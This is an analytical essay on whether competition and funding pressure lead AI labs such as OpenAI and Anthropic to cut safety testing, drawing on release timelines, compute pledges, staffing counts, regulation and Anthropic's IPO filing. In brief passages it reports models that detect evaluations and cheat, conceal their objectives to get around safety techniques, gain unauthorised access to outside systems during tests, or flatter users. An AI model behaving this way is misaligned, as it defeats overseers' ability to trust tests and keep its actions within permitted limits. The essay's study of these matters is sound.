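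OpenAI also has less to test before a release because its new framework no longer covers persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o's rating had been disputed. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and that it would handle the risk through other policies.

### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on many public rankings. On Monday 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Work on advertising and AI agents would have to wait. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator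 Sora for eight weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* describes a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but moved it up to 9 December.

OpenAI disputed this. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Fortune, 2025). The company had worked on the model for many months. Selected customers had tried it for several weeks, so a version must have existed before the memo.

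These facts don't rule out a change of date, since a company can spend months on a model and still bring its release forward by a week or two. But the memo probably didn't cause any change. According to an earlier report by Fortune (2025), Altman promised in the memo that a new model would come out the following week, so OpenAI must already have had a date in mind. If Gemini 3 affected the timing, it probably did so in the two weeks before Altman announced the code red.

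PM Global's *When Speed Beats Perfection*, a second-hand commentary, says managers overruled some employees who reportedly argued that GPT-5.2 needed more time. It doesn't explain what the extra time was for. Staff may have wanted to run more safety tests, or just to make the model better. Customers also spent weeks with GPT-5.2, but they were testing how well it did their work, which doesn't show why staff wanted more time. The GPT-5.2 case is therefore fairly good evidence of competitive pressure on a release date, but poor evidence that OpenAI shortened its evaluation window.

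The memo may also have affected safety because in it Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include users' one-click ratings. Schechner and colleagues reported that an earlier shift towards such feedback had greatly increased use of the product but had also helped to make GPT-4o excessively flattering, and that critics blamed it for worsening some users' mental illness. Altman now believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects. If he was wrong, competition would have made ChatGPT less safe without shortening the tests.

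### Whether worries about money set the date

By December 2025, investors were openly asking how OpenAI would pay for its compute commitments, and Fortune reported that the company was counting on raising another $100 billion. So this is the only release in the group that came when OpenAI had plausible reasons to worry about future funding, though money was still available.

Several accounts connect the code red with these worries. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* summarises a Wall Street Journal report as suggesting that Altman feared ChatGPT might lose popularity and fail to bring in enough cash to pay for the deals. *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Altman privately warned employees of economic trouble from Gemini 3. Gizmodo's *It’s Code Red Week for OpenAI* predicted that investors would ask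 harder questions if ChatGPT didn't recover.

In these accounts, the trouble starts with a better rival, which takes OpenAI's customers and revenue and leaves it struggling to pay its bills. None of them says that worries about money determined the release date. The fear of running short of money makes losing to a rival worse, as higher "enmity" does in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The case would be different if Altman had feared that investors were about to withdraw for reasons unconnected with Google, such as a fall in share prices, but nothing in these accounts suggests he did.

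The decision to postpone advertising is also evidence that OpenAI did not fear running out of cash soon. Advertising was a new source of revenue for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a company that expected to need money within months would more likely have hurried it. Altman chose to protect ChatGPT's popularity first, which makes sense if OpenAI expected to last long enough to profit from it later.

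### Investment deals with deadlines

Some of OpenAI's funding did depend on deadlines for changing its corporate structure. Investors in its $6.6 billion round of October 2024 reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut its contribution to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

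The restructuring was difficult because a non-profit controlled the business, and Altman wanted to separate them. In May 2025 OpenAI published a revised plan that gave Altman only part of what he wanted, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). The company completed the restructuring that October.

A lab has a reason to rush a release before a funding deadline only if the release helps it get the money. These deadlines look like the known closing dates before which economic models predict a rush of releases, but no release could have satisfied a condition about OpenAI's legal structure. The releases weren't obviously timed to the deadlines either. OpenAI released o3 about two weeks after agreeing to the SoftBank deal, and GPT-5.2 about six weeks after completing the restructuring.

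A successful model might have made investors more patient if the restructuring had run late. The full contracts are not public, and they could also contain conditions about products. On present evidence, though, the deadlines put pressure on OpenAI's lawyers and its negotiations with regulators but had no visible effect on its testing.

### Is rivalry enough to shorten tests?

GPT-4o provides the best evidence that a lab can hurry its safety tests without being short of money or expecting to be. OpenAI chose the launch date because of a competitor's event and spent extra money to meet it, and a member of the testing team admitted that the date had left less time for the tests. GPT-4o was probably not an isolated case. William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described an earlier pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, according to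 the Sun Journal.

It is harder to show that rivalry would be enough to shorten testing if a lab had no investors to impress. Kahn and colleagues attribute the rush over both GPT-4o and o1 to competition and to pressure to prove OpenAI's technical leadership to potential investors. A lab that relies on outside money always has some reason to impress investors. Microsoft's cuts to its ethics team are useful evidence because Microsoft could fund itself, and a manager there still gave the need for speed as the reason for the cuts.

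The long tests of GPT-4 also fit poorly with the idea that scarce money leads to short tests. OpenAI ran them between the summer of 2022 and March 2023, while technology shares and venture funding were falling, and ran the shorter tests during a boom. Competition fits this pattern better, because OpenAI had few serious competitors in 2022 and several by 2024. But OpenAI also had Microsoft's support during the downturn, and we can't separate the effects of competition, funding and better testing tools by comparing a few very different models.

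If a lab tests its next model for a week during a downturn, that alone won't show that the downturn was responsible, since OpenAI did the same when investors were competing to give it money. If testing already takes only a week, a lab can cut only a few more days, so a lab short of money might instead cut back on testers, slow expert studies, or the development of new tests.

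## What labs have promised and disclosed about safety spending

Outsiders can rarely see whether a lab has cut the people, chips and money it uses for safety testing. None of the five labs compared below (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI) appears to publish a yearly figure for safety spending. The best-documented case of a lab rationing safety work concerns a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

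### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI pledged the work 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over those four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The pledge didn't cover compute secured after July 2023. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

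The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between, but these sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's share was 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

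Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Goldman (2024) reported that their work would become part of the company's broader research.

OpenAI did not comment on Kahn's report. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. The change could have helped, because safety researchers may have more influence on the models when they work alongside everyone else. Holmes took that possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* but thought critics had good reason for doubt.

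In a letter that summer, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five US senators also asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it gave to safety. According to NDTV, OpenAI answered that it would honour the pledge and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. Its answer meant that it did not have to give a percentage.

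The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's answer, since it mentioned many teams. But OpenAI promised the compute for controlling superintelligent systems, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts ordinary product testing towards the 20%, it is interpreting the promise more broadly than the announcement supports.

### A shortage of chips

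OpenAI was short of compute at the time, but not of cash, since Microsoft had agreed at the start of 2023 to invest another $10 billion. More money couldn't end the shortage quickly, because data centres take so long to build. Managers had to divide a limited supply of chips between long-term safety research, products and training the next model.

The case is therefore evidence of what a lab's managers favour when resources are short, not evidence that they expected funding to stop. A downturn would recreate the same shortage only if investors withdrew while customers kept buying. If customers left instead, a team like Superalignment might get more compute than it had during the boom, but its members might lose their jobs, as the ethics staff at several technology companies did in 2022–23.

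The case also doesn't show that labs cut safety research first. Kahn's sources described how OpenAI treated the Superalignment team, but did not say how often it refused other researchers' requests for extra chips. If it refused most of them, Superalignment may have fared no worse than the rest.

Office politics could also explain part of the shortage. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after that. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without the only member influential enough to get it more chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, which would make OpenAI's priorities a more likely cause.

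### How 20% can become 0.5%

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The differences are larger if the lab is growing. If a hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples that amount each year, it has 4,000 units over four years. An allocation of 20% a year would total 800 units, compared with 200 units at 5% a year.

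| What the lab gives to safety | Share in year 1 | Share in year 4 | Share over all four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever compute it has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The senators and many journalists described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which resembles the first row. The words "secured to date" fit the other three rows better. Under the last row, a team that got 1% in its first year would be getting what the lab had promised. OpenAI also has until July 2027 to provide the compute, so nobody can yet prove that it broke the literal promise, even though it refused compute to the team it had called its main bet.

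One advantage of promising a fixed amount instead of a percentage is that the promise doesn't shrink in a downturn. If a lab lost half its compute, a promise of 20% of the total would also halve, while a promise of 20 units would stay the same.

### Counting people, money and papers

The most widely quoted figures on safety staff come from Olson's 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson calls the count a rough estimate. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of the safety staff and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

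The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades labs on 37 indicators of their safety practices, none of which is a safety budget. Seven outside experts assigned the grades using public documents and the labs' answers to a survey. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which didn't return the survey. That agrees with Olson's count, although both findings may partly reflect how little xAI discloses.

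| Lab | Full-time safety staff, early 2026 | Safety grade, July 2026 | Previous grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 170 with Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | About 200 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | About 170 with Anthropic | C | C |
| Meta | Not counted | D+ | D |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | F | D |

OpenAI has the most safety staff in this count but a lower grade than Anthropic. Staff numbers may be a poor guide to safety, or Olson's definition of safety work may suit some labs better than others. Two of the five grades fell while money was plentiful, so a lab's grade can get worse without a downturn.

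Another estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counts 604 full-time technical safety staff across the field, including organisations outside the labs. Such estimates often rely on what research teams publish, and they can miss engineers who spend only part of their time on safety. Outsiders also have to decide who counts as safety staff, for example whether to include someone who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

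OpenAI doesn't seem to define clearly what counts as safety work. Tech Brew reported that when the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety (dangers to humanity's survival), a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." A lab that counts safety-adjacent projects can report a higher share of spending on safety without changing its work.

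The share can also fall without any cuts. Epoch AI found that within a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's advertised openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a lab with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, its share drops from 5% to 3.3%. In a downturn, the share could rise if a lab laid off sales staff first, which would make the lab appear to care more about safety.

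Published research is easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* examines what share of the research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about safety, but warns that this share may have little to do with how much effort they put into safety. For example, a lab that publishes its safety research and keeps its other research secret would have a very high share.

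The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, has announced the largest sum. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cited the Foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, safety standards and basic safety research. In March 2026, the Foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion of this within a year. It hasn't said how it will divide the money between health and AI resilience. Even if the whole $1 billion went to AI resilience, it would equal about 3% of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

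This money is separate from OpenAI's own budget, but it still depends on the company's value, because the Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI. If investors lost faith in OpenAI, the Foundation would have less to give just as the company had a reason to cut its own safety work. Safety researchers lost funding in a similar way in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the company that had paid for it.

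Figures on compute for safety are even harder to find. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but these categories don't separate safety work from other work. Testing whether a model deceives its users and improving the code it writes both count as research. A lab could therefore move half the compute for its safety experiments to other research without changing the research total.

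### Testing is getting more expensive

A flat safety budget now buys less testing, because more capable models need harder tests. If a model gets almost every question right, the test can no longer measure how capable it is or distinguish it from its successor. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking," and that scores of 95% could mean companies were training their models on the tests.

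Harder tests take more compute because the tasks are longer, and they can also need expensive materials. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

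That is a lot of money for a small testing company, but OpenAI was losing about $57 million a day in 2025. If outside testers can't afford a test like this, it is probably because the labs haven't chosen to pay for it. One lab told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would be cheaper but could put real systems at risk.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says outside testers face shorter testing times, limited access and rising costs because they depend on the labs' goodwill. Some models can now also detect when they are being tested, and some cheat, so testers have to spend part of their reduced time checking whether good results are genuine.

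There is less evidence about the labs' own testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some of its older tests for mental-health risks had stopped being informative. It now uses simulated users that hold long conversations with the model and adapt to its answers. These tests are more realistic and almost certainly use more compute than checking a single reply.

A lab may skip a safety test for reasons other than saving money. Anyone can download and retrain gpt-oss, so OpenAI trained a version of it to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks and tested the worst that someone could do with it. OpenAI did not do this for GPT-5.5. It argued that outsiders can't retrain that model in the same way, so testing a version that doesn't refuse requests was enough. Whether or not that is right, someone who simply counted tests would record the decision as a cut.

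All this happened during an investment boom. Testers attribute it to faster releases, better models and high demand for compute, which would all exist without fear of a downturn. If funding became scarce, labs would start from a weaker position than in 2023, with harder tests to pay for and less time to run them.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the lab. OpenAI was still testing the models that hacked outside companies in July 2026. Earlier testing would also make a rushed release less dangerous, since much of the testing would be done before anyone set a release date. But it would make the evaluation window a worse measure of how much testing a lab does.

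### Would any rule stop the cuts?

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title refers to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

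The Accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

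These commitments would not prevent deep cuts. The auditors have no deadline, and the published list sets no minimum size for a safety team. A small team doing serious work would be an improvement at xAI, but OpenAI could dismiss most of its safety staff and still have a team. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

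A company can also abandon a voluntary commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because of what competitors might do. They did this while money was plentiful. Breaking a public agreement with the president might hurt them more, particularly if they wanted government contracts or help in a crisis.

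Laws are harder for labs to abandon than promises. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers labs' duties in New York and California, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes those in Illinois, and The Next Web (2026) reports on the European Union's new powers.

| Law | Main duties or powers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Labs publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
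| New York, RAISE Act | Labs with revenue above $500 million a year publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to the two above, with yearly independent audits | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them | Commission's powers since August 2026 |

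Neither the Accord nor any of these laws sets a binding minimum for the evaluation window or the safety budget. The EU's act requires companies to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice calls for adequate resources to do so, but signing the code is voluntary.

The closest thing the United States has to a minimum window comes from an executive order of June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that labs can give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. A lab that waited the full 30 days would also have about a month for its own tests. But the scheme is voluntary and doesn't let the government block a release, so a lab in a hurry could ignore it. The government does have other powers, and the same month the Commerce Department used export controls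 to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

The state laws mostly require labs to disclose what they do. California's law can also penalise a lab that doesn't follow its own published framework. If a lab's framework promised four weeks of testing for every major model, the lab could not quietly cut that to one. This gives labs a reason to avoid such specific promises, and the Future of Life Institute found that their frameworks sometimes lack measurable limits. A lab that expected a downturn could also rewrite its framework before making any cuts, but it would have to publish the new version, which would give outsiders a dated sign of the change.

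New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about what OpenAI earned every 40 minutes in 2025. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI in 2025, 3% would have been about $390 million. Even a fine that large might not deter a lab that expected to go bankrupt before it had to pay. The European Commission's power to restrict sales could have more effect, because a lab short of cash needs the revenue from its European customers.

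## Anthropic's stock-market listing in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's IPO raised more money than any previous IPO. The company already had more than $140 billion available, so it was not about to run out. But the listing made a very large sum depend on a particular date, much like the known closing date in the economic models. If such dates affect how labs test and release models, the effect might be visible around this one.

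### A record sale

On 18 November, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX had set the previous IPO record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic announced that it had received $91.6 billion of this, while existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26.0 billion for non-voting shares.

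Anthropic's IPO price was above the range that investors had expected and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The shares rose 17% on their first day, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Anthropic would have raised about $20 billion more if it had sold the same shares at that higher price. Anthropic could raise money easily, although OpenAI had postponed its own IPO.

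### Could Anthropic survive a downturn?

According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September. Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. In the third quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. Its costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

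Anthropic's compute commitments are much larger than its cash. Its S-1 of 26 October left the total blank, so commentators added up the contracts themselves, and Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of this comes from contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments.

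Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion within a year of 30 September, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It expects to pay nearly half of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030.

The table uses these figures to estimate roughly how much money Anthropic would have left for salaries and everything else if growth stopped. It assumes that Anthropic signs no new contracts, has to pay half of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030 and can't raise any more money.

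| Revenue from October 2026 to the end of 2030 | Without the IPO money | With the IPO money |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | $13 billion short | $105 billion left |
| A quarter below that rate | $85 billion short | $33 billion left |
| Half that rate | $157 billion short | $39 billion short |

The calculation leaves out the contracts Anthropic could end and the payments outside the total. It still suggests that before the IPO, Anthropic would have needed new investors or lenders if its revenue had stopped growing. After the IPO, the company could probably manage without them for several years, provided it kept most of its customers.

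A lab that expects a funding downturn can prepare by selling shares early to raise more than it needs now, instead of rushing out its next model. The racing models do not include this option. Preparing for a downturn may have been one of Anthropic's motives for its IPO, since it had little immediate need for cash. But it also had huge contracts to pay for and existing shareholders who wanted to sell, so the IPO does not prove that it expected a downturn.

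### Buying compute too early or too late

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei had warned that buying too much compute could bankrupt a lab. But in 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated how much compute it would need, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

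Amodei preferred to order cautiously because buying too little reduced Anthropic's profits, while buying too much could have ruined the company. But after signing contracts worth $895 billion, Anthropic is more exposed to the danger he described than it was when he gave the interview.

The contracts could also put pressure on the company before it ran out of cash. Mills reports that Anthropic's failure to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and threaten its access to compute. A lab about to miss a payment would have a strong reason to release a model that could bring in revenue quickly. With its present reserves, Anthropic is a long way from that position.

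### What Anthropic told investors about safety and speed

The risk factors in the S-1 run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. They cover several ways money, safety and competition could conflict, although commentators have sometimes claimed more than Anthropic wrote.

Anthropic told investors that it decides on releases case by case and, based on its assessments, may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). In its final prospectus, it added that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*). Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 nevertheless plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety,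 because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible.

Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and warned that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills concludes that pressure from public investors could increasingly bring the company's commercial ambitions into conflict with its safety commitments. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up AI research, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

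According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." If so, a lab would have to test for longer to learn as much as before.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Amodei (2026) had taken a similar position in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, whatever other labs did, but said that limiting the speed of progress would need coordination across the industry and, for some measures, government support.

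Such warnings are weak evidence of what a company intends. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, while adding another paragraph takes almost no effort. A statement that Anthropic may withhold a model protects the company if it does so, but doesn't oblige it to. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out that harms to other people appear in the document only as possible costs to Anthropic. The company even warned that people suing it could quote its public statements about AI's dangers.

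Anthropic's statements about past events are better evidence, because a false statement of fact could expose it to lawsuits. For example, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that it had delayed the training of a new model in order to improve security.

### Who can overrule profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law therefore allows them to put safety ahead of revenue, but it doesn't specify when they should.

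The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep that balance. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share through a separate company. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would take control only once enough founders had left. He thinks the Trust is a good body for governing a company but not one designed for AI safety. Outside shareholders have little power to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma notes that they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing, and keep them throughout the case. A stake that large would probably cost tens of billions of dollars at the IPO price.

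Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and release plans are adequate. If a plan relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other labs already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve the risk report.

These arrangements protect managers from shareholders who are angry about a missed revenue target. They do much less to stop managers who want to go ahead, since Amodei is the chief executive and one of the founders who control the votes. They also don't constrain lenders, suppliers or potential buyers of new shares, who could put more pressure on Anthropic in a downturn than its existing shareholders could. In other industries, workplaces became less safe after lenders gained more power over the companies that ran them.

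Sharma suggests that before a launch, a board should ask its finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect the company. Anthropic could afford one. Its total costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, so three months without any revenue would have used up about 12% of the money it had available in September. A delayed release would cost far less, because customers would keep paying for existing models. If revenue stayed flat for one quarter instead of growing by another 47%, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in sales. The main reason not to delay would therefore be the risk of falling behind competitors.

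### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute linked some such retreats to competition. The rule in Anthropic's policy about risks that other labs already pose also reflects competition.

Amodei explained his objection to stopping in two essays later in the year. In September, he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable," but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did want to slow down, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well, and that a coordinated slowdown would let labs take that time without giving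 up their commercial advantage. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms would both be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone.

Critics see the dropped promise as evidence that Anthropic puts the AI race first. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a lab that races to set a good example also pushes others to race. He adds that Amodei himself accepts that a lab can set an example without being in the lead.

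*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing for its IPO. An industry-wide slowdown could help preserve that lead, so the proposal may have served the company's interests even if Amodei's concern was sincere.

The stated reasons for dropping the promise were competitors and authoritarian governments, not funding. Anthropic wasn't short of money either, having raised $30 billion that month. Investors may have preferred a company that had not promised to stop, which would have given Anthropic a financial motive even during a boom. But there is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision, and competition is enough to explain it.

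### Releases before and after the sale

Researchers had access to Claude Opus 5.5 by October, and Epoch AI published its tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on 17 November. Both models therefore seem to have been available before Anthropic set its share price.

| Date in 2026 | The share sale | Models and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | |
| 2 November | It publishes an amended version | It expects that AI may soon speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy |
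| 17 November | | Epoch AI publishes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices its shares | |
| 19 November | Trading begins | EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model |
| 20 November | The sale closes | |
| 30 November | The share price rises | Amodei discusses the delay in his second essay |

Anthropic had a strong financial reason to release its best model before 18 November. A 5% higher share price would have raised another $5.9 billion, more than four weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. As in the earlier worked example, a more valuable release gives a lab a reason to spend less time testing.

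But Anthropic's models had also recently compared badly with OpenAI's, which gave it a reason to hurry even without an IPO. It might have released Fable 5.2 at the same time anyway. The release date alone also doesn't show whether Anthropic shortened its tests, because that depends on when the model was ready to test. The timing is therefore consistent with pressure from the IPO, but it isn't good evidence of it.

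The delay to the next model is better documented. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, by more than a month. It wanted to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

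The delay received much more attention on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treated it as a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a broader pause on the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because pausing the release of a finished model could give testers more time with it, while starting its training later doesn't.

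Anthropic released a strong model before the sale, and the essay came afterwards. However, the prospectus had already disclosed the training delay, so investors could read about it before trading began. The essay may have come later because companies tend to limit their public statements while they are selling shares. The timing therefore does not clearly show that Anthropic became cautious only once it had the money, as a theoretical model with a known closing date would predict.

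Still, the delay was only a mild test of Anthropic's willingness to put safety before funding, because a model that had not started training in November could not have helped sell shares that month. Postponing a finished model that investors were waiting to see would have been a much greater sacrifice.

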